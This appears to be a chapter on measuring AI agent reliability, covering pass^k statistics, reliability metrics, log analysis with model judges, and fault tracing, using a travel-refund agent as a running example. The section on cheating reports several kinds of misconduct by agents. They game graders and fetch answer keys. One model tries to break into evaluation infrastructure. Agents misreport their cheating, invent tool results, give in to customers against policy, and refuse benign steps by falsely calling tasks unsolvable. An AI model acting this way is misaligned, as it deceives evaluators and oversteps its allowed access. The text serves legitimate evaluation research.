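Pass@k suits work where somebody can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing code that has to pass tests. An agent that issues refunds gets only one attempt per customer, so the firm can't choose the best of several. Yao and colleagues therefore used pass^k in τ-bench.

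The two measures can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. For example, suppose agent A always solves the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass@8 | 60% | 99.9% |
| pass^8 | 60% | 1.7% |

Agent B's pass^8 is 0.6^8, or about 0.017. Both agents get the same share of refunds right, but A's failures are easy to find. If a few trials per task show that A fails whenever a customer has paid with two cards, the firm can send those cases to its staff. Until the firm acts on that pattern, A is no better for customers than B. B has no such pattern to act on, but it would be the better choice if somebody could check each result and rerun the agent when it fails.

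Running exactly *k* trials per task gives only a rough estimate of pass^k, because each task counts as either 0 or 1. A better method is to run a larger number of trials, *n*, and count the successes, *c*. The estimate for each task is then the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes. This equals C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

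For example, if an agent passes six of eight trials and *k* is 4, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate is 21%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power, (6/8)^4, gives 32%. This shortcut is too high on average because the power raises the estimate after a lucky result by more than it lowers it after an unlucky one. Counting groups is unbiased because any group of *k* trials has a chance of *p*^*k* of being all successes, where *p* is the agent's true success rate, so the share of such groups is also *p*^*k* on average. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

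Real agents fall between A and B. Zheng and colleagues ran every E-Bench task three times, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in 72.0% of trials. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would have passed all three trials on 37% of tasks and at least one on 98%. It actually passed all three on 57.6% and at least one on 83.0%. So it failed all three trials on 17% of tasks, and its result changed from trial to trial on another 25%.

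### How many trials a claim needs

An agent with a true failure rate of *f* has probability (1 − *f*)^*n* of passing all *n* independent trials. If it does pass them all, the highest failure rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%. That rate is *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate that remains possible at 95% confidence |
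|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So even if the travel firm's agent had passed all 20 tasks, it might still get one refund in seven wrong. After a hundred trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 60 wrong refunds a year for a firm that handles 2,000. A single failure in those hundred trials raises that upper limit to about 4.7%.

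Comparing two agents takes even more trials. If one agent succeeds 90% of the time and the other 95%, and they work on different tasks, a tester needs about 430 tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated trials on one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. Suppose a tester gives agent A five tasks and runs each of them 20 times. If the agent can solve all five, which has a probability of about 8%, it passes all 100 trials. The tester would then conclude from the table that its failure rate is below 3%, when it actually fails 40% of tasks.

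Survey statisticians have a correction for this problem. Running *m* trials on each of *T* tasks gives as much information about new tasks as running *Tm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) trials, each on a different task, where *ρ* is the correlation between two trials on the same task. Repeats add no information about new tasks for agent A, whose *ρ* is 1, but count in full for agent B, whose *ρ* is 0. GPT-5.5's results on E-Bench imply a *ρ* of about 0.58, so its 969 trials on 323 tasks gave as much information as about 450 trials on different tasks. A firm that wants to know how its agent will handle new requests should therefore put its effort into writing more tasks, and repeat trials mainly to see how steady the agent is.

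Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add that a claim of reliability means little unless it comes with a definition of failure and the conditions in which it holds. For the travel firm, the definition might cover skipped identity checks as well as wrong amounts, and the conditions might be refund requests in English for bookings under €1,000. If the firm changes the model, the instructions or a tool, the earlier evidence no longer holds for the affected parts, and it has to test them again.

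Pan and colleagues also warn against multiplying the reliabilities of parts that may fail together. If a refund agent makes a mistake in 5% of cases and a second agent misses 5% of those mistakes, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 0.25% of cases end in an uncaught mistake. But two agents that use the same model may misread the same clause of the refund policy, and then the second will approve the first one's error.

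### Twelve metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure reliability separately from accuracy. It takes four questions from engineering standards in fields such as aviation and nuclear power: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it keeps working when conditions change, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. The paper turns these questions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

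| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often the agent took each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average edit distance between runs' action sequences, as a share of the longer one |
| | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the average of (standard deviation / mean) for cost, time and so on |
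| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool faults / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure |
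| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, among tasks with a violation |

If the refund agent reads the policy before the booking in one run and after it in another, the mix of actions is the same and scores 1. The order scores 0.5, because two of the four tool calls are in different positions. This difference in order matters to a firm that wants to audit the agent's work, but hardly to one that only cares about the refund. Rabanser and colleagues accept that some users will want to leave such metrics out. For example, a brainstorming tool should not give the same ideas every time.

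Outcome consistency measures how closely an agent's runs on the same task agree, whether they succeed or fail. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent passes all or none of them, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1. Some runs agree by chance, so an agent that passed or failed each of the five runs by coin toss would score 0.2 on average, not 0.

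An earlier version of this metric mistakenly gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results across runs, so four passes out of five counted the same as three. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results site, credits four outside readers with finding the mistake. The tracker and the final paper have the corrected formula, but Princeton University's *Methodology* page still has the old one.

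The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency is the average of its scores for outcomes, actions and resources, so the two action metrics share one third of its weight. Predictability is the Brier score alone, because that score already reflects both calibration and discrimination. Robustness is the average of its three metrics.

### How the trials were altered

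Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require tasks such as searching the web, reading files and calculating, and its grader checks for an exact answer. The second consisted of the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench in which an audit had found no errors. The agents attempted every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it.

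For the paraphrase tests, GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried person, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. The published procedure discards any version shorter than ten characters but includes no check that the meaning survived. In one published example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a reworded version names Paris, which saves the agent a step.

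For the environment tests, the team changed the format of data and tools but not the content. The time `14:00:00` became `2:00 PM`, and the field `flight_number` became `flightNumber`. These changes should not affect an agent that understands what it reads.

Fault injection means making tools fail on purpose. The team's software selected each tool call for a fault with probability 0.2, then chose the type of fault at random. The most common types were timeouts (30%), server errors (25%) and refusals because of too many requests (20%). Pan and colleagues would class this as accelerated testing, in which engineers make stress more frequent than in normal use so that weaknesses appear sooner.

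The test was milder than a 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees any error, and the successive retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. A call selected for a fault therefore fails for good with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%, so only about 2% of all calls return an error to the agent. When a call fails for good, the software returns the error without running the tool. The test therefore leaves out the case where a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, and the agent pays again.

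To measure predictability, the team had each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task. Many of the more advanced methods need access to a model's internals, which customers of the big AI companies don't have. To measure safety, the team used GPT-4o to check the logs for broken rules, such as a wrong refund amount or a skipped identity check. Violations of low, medium and high severity had weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

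### What the 15 models showed

Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the 24 months. On the tracker, which combines the two benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

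The results of two models on the airline tasks show the detail behind such averages. The figures come from Princeton University's pages *Claude 3 Haiku*, on a small model from March 2024, and *GPT-5.2*, on a leading model from December 2025.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 |
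| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Safety (reported separately) | 0.55 | 0.97 |

Accuracy tripled, but consistency rose by only 0.06. GPT-5.2's outcome consistency of 0.795 implies that its result changed between runs on a fifth to a third of the tasks. Haiku's results were consistent mostly because it failed repeatedly. Its robustness score was higher than GPT-5.2's partly because an agent that solves few tasks has few successes to lose when conditions change.

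Among the 15 models, smaller ones were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. Agents were also more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order of those actions, and their use of time and money varied widely, especially on GAIA.

Most agents scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and changed formats. Few errors reached the agents, though, so the result for faults is weak evidence of how they would handle a tool that is down for an hour. Rewording the instructions had more effect. On the tracker, scores for prompt robustness range from 0.76 to 0.96, and some models lost far more accuracy on GAIA than on the airline tasks. The researchers attribute this difference to how many actions are available. An airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from,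 so a slight misreading often leads to the same tool call, while on the open web it can lead to a completely different search.

The paper also reports that newer models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. Part of this improvement comes from higher accuracy alone. An agent that claimed 90% confidence after every task would get a Brier score (higher is better here) of 0.35 at Haiku's accuracy and 0.67 at GPT-5.2's. The two models scored 0.38 and 0.69, so nearly the whole difference comes from GPT-5.2 being right more often. Some of the improvement elsewhere is real. On GAIA, Claude models' confidence tracked their results well, and Opus 4.7's was lower than its success rate.

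A firm that wants to send doubtful refunds to a person needs discrimination more than calibration, because it has to know which cases are doubtful. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence identified their failures no better than chance, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better, so asking the agent whether it is sure is a weak safeguard.

Safety improved the most. GPT-4o found a broken rule in 64% of Haiku's airline tasks and in 5% of GPT-5.2's. But GPT-5.2's violations were almost as serious as Haiku's, with an average weight of 0.63 against 0.70. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but in the tracker, nine of the 15 agents have an average weight above 0.5, the value for a medium violation. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation.

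Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that causes serious harm in 1% of its tasks and no harm in the rest would have a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. If it scored 0.81 on the other three dimensions, including safety in the average would raise its overall score to about 0.86. They recommend treating safety as a condition that an agent has to meet before anyone looks at its other scores.

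### How far the results reach

Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and 26 tasks is a small sample. For an agent that scores 80% on those tasks, the standard error is between 3.5 and 8 percentage points, depending on how often repeated trials agree, so a ten-point gap between two models could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's loss from reworded instructions amounts to about two tasks. The finding that reliability has risen slowly is better supported than any ranking of models, since it appears across many models and both benchmarks.

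The researchers acknowledge three limits. They ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, and a different scaffold might retry failed calls or check its work more carefully. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's reading of the logs, and it can misread them. Setting randomness to zero may also make the agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

They also answer the objection that reliability metrics will become redundant once agents are capable enough, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. They agree that this would be true of a perfect agent, but current agents are far from perfect and new benchmarks keep getting harder. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do.

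The reply is convincing for today's agents, though the objection becomes somewhat stronger as accuracy rises. An agent that averages 60% can have a pass^8 anywhere from 1.7% to 60%. At an average of 99%, pass^8 can't be lower than 92%, so measuring consistency adds less information. High accuracy doesn't limit how severe failures are, because the remaining 1% of tasks could all end in serious damage. A 99% success rate on one set of instructions also may not hold when customers phrase their requests differently.

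### Nearly perfect models under repetition and variation

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark from Google, to test what happens near the top of the scale. The benchmark has 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They come in 136 families of four. Questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture.

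The team asked each of 18 models every question six times and calculated the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times over, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Varying the question caused most of this fall. For the five best models, requiring four correct answers to the same question lowered the average only from 96.9% to 95.5%. Requiring four correct answers to every one of the four questions in the family lowered the average to 85.8%. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others in the family, so success with one version is weak evidence of success with the next. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.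 That version produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together produced 11.

These results describe models rather than agents, because each trial was a single question and answer without tools. Kelly and colleagues chose this format so that no scaffold could affect the result. They also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so 85.8% is not an estimate of how models do on everyday questions. The design is easier to apply to agents than the numbers are. The travel firm could write its cancellation request in four different ways, run each version four times, and count the task as passed only if all 16 trials end with the right refund.

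## Reading the logs: what the agent did on the way to its result

If all 16 of those trials end with the right refund in the database, the travel firm still doesn't know whether the agent checked who was asking, or whether it read the refund policy or guessed. The firm has to read the logs to find out. *Log analysis* means reading logs systematically to learn how an agent reached its results and whether the test worked as intended. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that nobody should trust an agent's score without it.

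### From a score to a decision

Someone who chooses an agent because of its score infers that the agent has the skill being tested, that the skill will be useful in real work, and that the agent is safe to use. A pass or fail result can't confirm any of these inferences.

A score can overstate an agent's skill. AssistantBench tests whether agents can find information on the web, and Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers, either on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, or in a research paper. On scientific coding tasks, some agents wrote plausible values directly into their programs to pass the tests. A scaffold can also leak answers. One scaffold in τ-bench's official code shows the model worked examples taken from the test itself. Kapoor's team spent about $1,000 on trials with this scaffold before finding the problem through log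 analysis and discarding the results.

A score can also be too low. Kapoor and colleagues looked for obstacles in the test environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing software package. They found at least one in 40% of failed tasks on CORE-Bench, 44% on SciCode and 56% on AssistantBench. An obstacle did not always cause the failure, and on SciCode 28% of successful runs had met one too.

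Even a real skill may not be useful in practice. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests. A web agent may be good at research but stop at every CAPTCHA. Logs can also show progress that the score doesn't reflect. Agents solved fewer than 10% of SciCode tasks, but the agents that wrote tests for their own code did better on the intermediate steps.

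Benchmark scores are weakest as evidence that an agent is safe to use, because graders usually treat all failures alike. A web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card number. Kapoor and colleagues found agents paying with the wrong card in flight-booking tasks. A passing score can also hide harmful behavior. In a study of web agents that Kirgis and colleagues cite, agents violated the written policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

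### Agents that cheat on tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. An agent that uses a loophole nobody had forbidden is still cheating, because its score no longer measures the intended skill.

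CAISI distinguishes two forms. In *solution contamination*, the agent gets information that it would not have in the situation the test imitates. For example, on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for the string and submitted what it found. CAISI identified three such solutions by GPT-5 and one by o3. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the software that already contained the bug fix.

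In *grader gaming*, the agent satisfies the grader without doing the task. One bug report described a check in the code that failed when it shouldn't, and o4-mini switched off the check. On CVE-Bench, where agents must attack a server through a specified flaw, GPT-4o sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted this.

Cheating rarely succeeded on most of these benchmarks. CAISI found that o4-mini successfully gamed the tests on 5 of 498 SWE-bench tasks, which adds one percentage point to its score. Small benchmarks are more vulnerable, and several models found the same loopholes in CVE-Bench, which has 15 tasks. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models that CAISI checked for this had tried to guess the string in at least one Cybench puzzle.

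The instructions were partly to blame. CAISI had not told agents that they couldn't look up walkthroughs. On CVE-Bench, it had banned "any additional information" about the flaw, even though it considered downloading the source code legitimate. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how it then rewrote the rules, took its coding tests offline and restricted internet access in its security tests.

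Newer models still cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a model judge to search the logs of its cybersecurity tests, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the judge may miss cases. It saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. In one test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

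The tool calls and results in the log are better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own account. When AISI questioned models about their cheating attempts, the models described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record, since several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

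### How to analyse a set of logs

Kirgis and colleagues propose a method that begins with **choosing a target**, because the target determines how much proof the analyst needs. If the travel firm wants to know whether its agent ever pays a refund without an identity check, a few confirmed cases are enough, and the main danger is missing them. Finding out whether rereading the policy makes the agent more accurate requires labels with few false positives and few false negatives.

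The analyst then **confirms that the log is complete**. The agent's instructions need particular care because they come partly from the benchmark, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model's developer. Without the task's rules, nobody can tell whether a web search was cheating. CAISI found that its model judges struggled to tell from the log whether an agent had succeeded, so it gave them the result. The judges also raised fewer false alarms once they had a description of the intended solution.

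The analyst next writes **a rubric**, a procedure for deciding whether a log contains the behaviour in question. To do this, the analyst starts with a broad question, reads some logs, and narrows the question to specific conditions. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with passes that took suspiciously few steps, trials that ran into a limit, and cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

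In their own example, agents scored unexpectedly low on Cybench. When they read the logs, they saw agents declining key steps as "too dangerous". A keyword search for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able" missed many of these refusals, so they wrote a four-category rubric for a model judge: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. While checking the labels, they noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable, so they added this to the definition of an indirect refusal.

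Some model judges begin to carry out the task instead of grading it, so the prompt has to state that the log is material to assess. Others report things that aren't in the log, which is less likely if they have to cite the relevant passage. CAISI started with judges that flagged too much, because people could discard false alarms but would never see a case the judges had missed. It also ran several judges and used their disagreements to find unclear rules.

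The analyst then **checks the judge's labels against human labels**, using logs that played no part in writing the rubric. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling from every category, including logs that the judge did not flag, and hiding the judge's verdicts from the human labellers. The analyst can then measure the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged logs that contain the behaviour, and its *recall*, the share of logs with the behaviour that it flagged.

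The analyst **relates the labels to outcomes** only after this, first by comparing how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. Kapoor and colleagues found tool errors in 98% of failed SciCode runs but also in 100% of successful ones, so the presence of tool errors does not explain the failures. On CORE-Bench, agents that recovered from a failed search succeeded 28.8% of the time, about three times the 9.7% rate for the rest. This does not prove that recovering caused the success, since recovery may be easier on easy tasks. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment.

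### An audit of τ-bench's airline tasks

To demonstrate the method, Kirgis and colleagues analysed the logs of 13 models on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks where stronger models did worse than weaker ones. Two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read logs of failed trials along with the airline's policy and the answer key. Under the rubric, the judges could attribute a failure to the task only if the agent had obeyed the policy and reasonably followed the customer's instructions, and a flaw in the task was the best explanation. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

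They found 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin.

Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 (the chance of passing all five trials of a task) from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that agents had passed all five trials on only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks, which made up half of the benchmark.

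The corrected figure is probably closer to the truth, but the audit could only raise scores. The rubric stopped if the agent had passed, so the audit couldn't detect tasks that were too easy to pass, such as those an agent can pass by staying silent. The list of faulty tasks is also partly a matter of judgement. A separate audit by researchers at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were on Kirgis and colleagues' list.

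In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. The researchers used a model judge to find trials in which the customer talked the agent into an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

The benchmark counts giving in to a customer as one failure, the same as booking the wrong flight, but a company would lose money each time an agent gave in, and customers might learn to push for it. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that some of these agents would probably do catastrophically worse with real customers who push back. Thirteen tasks with simulated customers are not enough to support that conclusion, but the comparison does show that pass^5 is a poor way to choose between two agents if customers are likely to argue.

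### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the travel firm has 1,000 logs and doesn't know that the agent broke a serious rule in 20 of them. A model judge catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other logs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No violation | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags are right, a precision of 27%. The same judge would have had a precision of 95% (450 of 475 flags) if half of the logs had contained violations. When a behaviour is rare, most flags are false alarms because there are so many innocent logs to flag by mistake. Precision measured on a sample with plenty of violations is therefore a poor guide to how the judge will do on ordinary logs.

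The flags are still useful if somebody reads them, since 67 logs are much less work than 1,000. But the firm shouldn't report them as a violation rate, because 6.7% is more than three times the true rate of 2%. In principle it can correct for the judge's errors:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), which is 2%. This estimate is sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. From the same flags, the firm would estimate a violation rate of 0.8% if it assumed a false-alarm rate of 6%, and 3.1% if it assumed 4%.

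The two missed violations are harder to find. If the firm reads 100 of the 933 unflagged logs at random, it has only about a 20% chance of finding at least one of them. When a single violation could cause serious harm, it makes sense to have the judge flag more logs and accept the extra reading.

A second judge can reduce the false alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would also flag about 16 of the 18 real violations but only two or three of the 49 false alarms. But real judges tend to share mistakes. In the airline audit, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks and Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged nine. Their published totals imply that both wrongly flagged the same six or seven tasks, compared with about four if their mistakes had been independent. The sample is small, but the overlap is a reason not to treat agreement between two models as confirmation.

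### How well model judges agree with people

Agreement between people and model judges depends heavily on the question. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, had three people label 100 logs of agents using simulated calendar, weather and medical tools, then compared the majority verdict with model judges' verdicts. The results appear below with those of the other studies. *Kappa* is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. *F1* combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is the best.

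| Study | What the judge had to decide | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | Did the agent refuse the task? | F1 of 0.998 on 400 logs |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Did the agent break an instruction? | Precision of 0.87 on AssistantBench and 0.94 on τ-bench |
| Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5 | Is the task faulty? | Precision of 0.66, recall of 0.92 |
| Kirgis and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 | Is the task faulty? | Precision of 0.73, recall of 0.96 |
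| Gurram | Is the agent's answer correct? | Kappa from 0.21 to 0.72 over 17 combinations of judge and prompt |

A refusal is usually obvious from the log, but deciding that a task is faulty requires comparing the policy, the customer's instructions and the answer key. In the airline audit, the researchers found exactly half of the tasks faulty, so chance agreement is 50%. GPT-5 agreed with them on 72% of tasks, which gives a kappa of 0.44. That may overstate the agreement, because the researchers checked the tasks after the judges had produced an initial list. Kapoor and colleagues' figures come only from flagged logs, so they don't measure how much the judge missed.

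Human labellers can also be wrong, even when they agree with one another. Gurram's three labellers had a kappa of 0.88. But they and the model judges had to compare the agents' answers with reference texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describe the task but don't give the weather. Gurram therefore wrote a rule-based checker that works out what the tools should have returned and compares this with the log. The checker disagreed with the labellers' majority on 18 of 85 logs. The recomputed tool results supported the checker in 16 of the 18 and the labellers in none, with two ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had called no tool and had described a plausible result.

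Depending on the model, this kind of fabrication, in which an agent reported tool results without running any tool, appeared in 0% to 42.5% of logs. It happened largely because the scaffold let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same output, and then never ran the call. A few lines of code can detect this by checking whether the log contains a tool result. The travel firm could also use code to confirm that an identity check comes before every refund, and keep the model judge for questions such as whether an email promised the money too soon.

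### Is log analysis necessary?

One objection to reading logs is that it only makes up for badly built benchmarks. If designers closed the loopholes and corrected the answer keys, nobody would need to read the logs. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory but reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. CAISI found several of its loopholes by reading logs, which supports their reply. Once a loophole is known, though, closing it is better than watching for it in the logs. Blocking internet access, for example, stops an agent from downloading the answer even if the judge is unreliable.

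A test is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so an unexpected route to success is a problem only if the agent couldn't use it in real work. When Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that benefited the customer, it could have used the same route in real work, which supports those who argue that only outcomes matter. But an agent that passes by finding the answer key will not have one when it handles the travel firm's refunds. Evaluators need the log to tell these two cases apart.

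The most serious objection is that model judges have the same weaknesses as the agents whose logs they read, so the judge has to be evaluated too, and then whatever evaluated the judge. Reading long logs several times is also expensive, and the money could pay for more trials. Kirgis and colleagues answer the first objection by arguing that recognising a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That is plausible for refusals, but less so for faulty tasks, where a third of GPT-5's flags were wrong. Dubois and colleagues list how quickly judges get worse with longer logs as an open question, and AISI still has people review the logs for every capability evaluation it publishes. In practice, the chain of evaluators ends when a person or a program checks a label against firm evidence, such as a tool's recorded output.

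Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few logs closely provides more information than running more trials. This is true when the test itself may be broken. Reading a few logs first could have saved Kapoor and colleagues most of the $1,000 they spent on the leaky scaffold. But only more trials can narrow the travel firm's estimate of how often its agent fails a sound test.

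## Tracing a failure to the model, the scaffold, a tool or another agent

The travel firm may know how often its refund agent fails but not what to repair. The fault could be in the model, the instructions, the scaffold, a tool, or another agent that passed on bad information. Ordinary programs often stop with an error message near the point where they break. But *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, reports that failed runs often finish without any such signal. Someone then has to trace the fault back from the wrong result.

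### Kinds of failure

| Failure | Example from the refund agent | Where the fault may be |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool or argument | The agent refunds €48, the fee the firm keeps, instead of €192 | Model, tool description |
| Tool result misread or invented | The refund tool returns "pending" and the agent writes that the money has arrived | Model, tool, scaffold |
| Lost context | The customer wants to cancel only if the hotel can't move her dates. The scaffold drops that message to save space, and the agent cancels | Scaffold |
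| Conflicting instructions | The policy promises 80%, but an old line in the standing instructions says 70% | Instructions |
| Early error carried forward | The agent opens the booking of a customer with the same surname, then does every later step correctly | Model, look-up tool |
| Loop | The agent looks up the same booking until it reaches the cap on steps | Model, scaffold |
| Missed stop | The customer writes back that she will keep the booking, and the agent cancels it anyway | Scaffold, model |
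| Too much permission | A customer only asks what she would get back, and the agent, which can pay without approval, pays | Permissions, model |
| Bad handover | An agent that sorts the post reports "wants refund" but omits that she is cancelling one of two rooms | Either agent, or the format between them |

A failure may become visible far from its cause. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for tracing failures to an agent's instructions and documents, includes an example with a planted conflict between two instructions. Company policy lets invoices under $25,000 skip the procurement department, but the agent's instruction file still gives a limit of $50,000. A $45,000 invoice therefore goes straight to accounts payable. The agent then ignores two fields in the data, one that requires a procurement review and one that lists the approval as pending. Someone who read only the last steps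 would blame the model, although the failure began with the outdated instruction file.

Systems of several agents can also lose information at each handover. In one case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later ones gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Permissions can also become unclear. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions in some hierarchies, even where the agents completed more tasks. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures among agents that keep information private from one another, such as an agent never discovering that another could do the job.

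### Parts that pass alone and fail together

Suppose the firm's look-up tool writes dates with the day first. On 6 August a customer cancels a €240 booking that starts on 9 August, so she is not entitled to a refund under the policy. The tool returns `09/08/2026`. The model reads this as 8 September, calculates that she has cancelled a month ahead, and calls the refund tool with €192. The scaffold pays the refund because it is under the €200 limit.

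Every part had passed its own test. The tool returned the correct date, and the scaffold enforced the limit. The model had applied the policy correctly in all the firm's test cases, but those happened to use dates such as `24/08/2026`, which can be read only one way. The fault is in the connection between the tool and the model, and it is intermittent. Swapping day and month changes the meaning of only 132 dates a year, so the agent would read nearly two thirds of arrival dates correctly.

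Three kinds of test help find such faults. A *component test* runs one part alone. The firm can call the refund tool with €192 and check that it pays that sum once. An *integration test* connects two or more real parts and replaces everything else with fixed inputs. The firm can give the model the look-up tool's real output for 9 August and check which refund the model requests. A *whole-task test* covers every step from the customer's email to the database.

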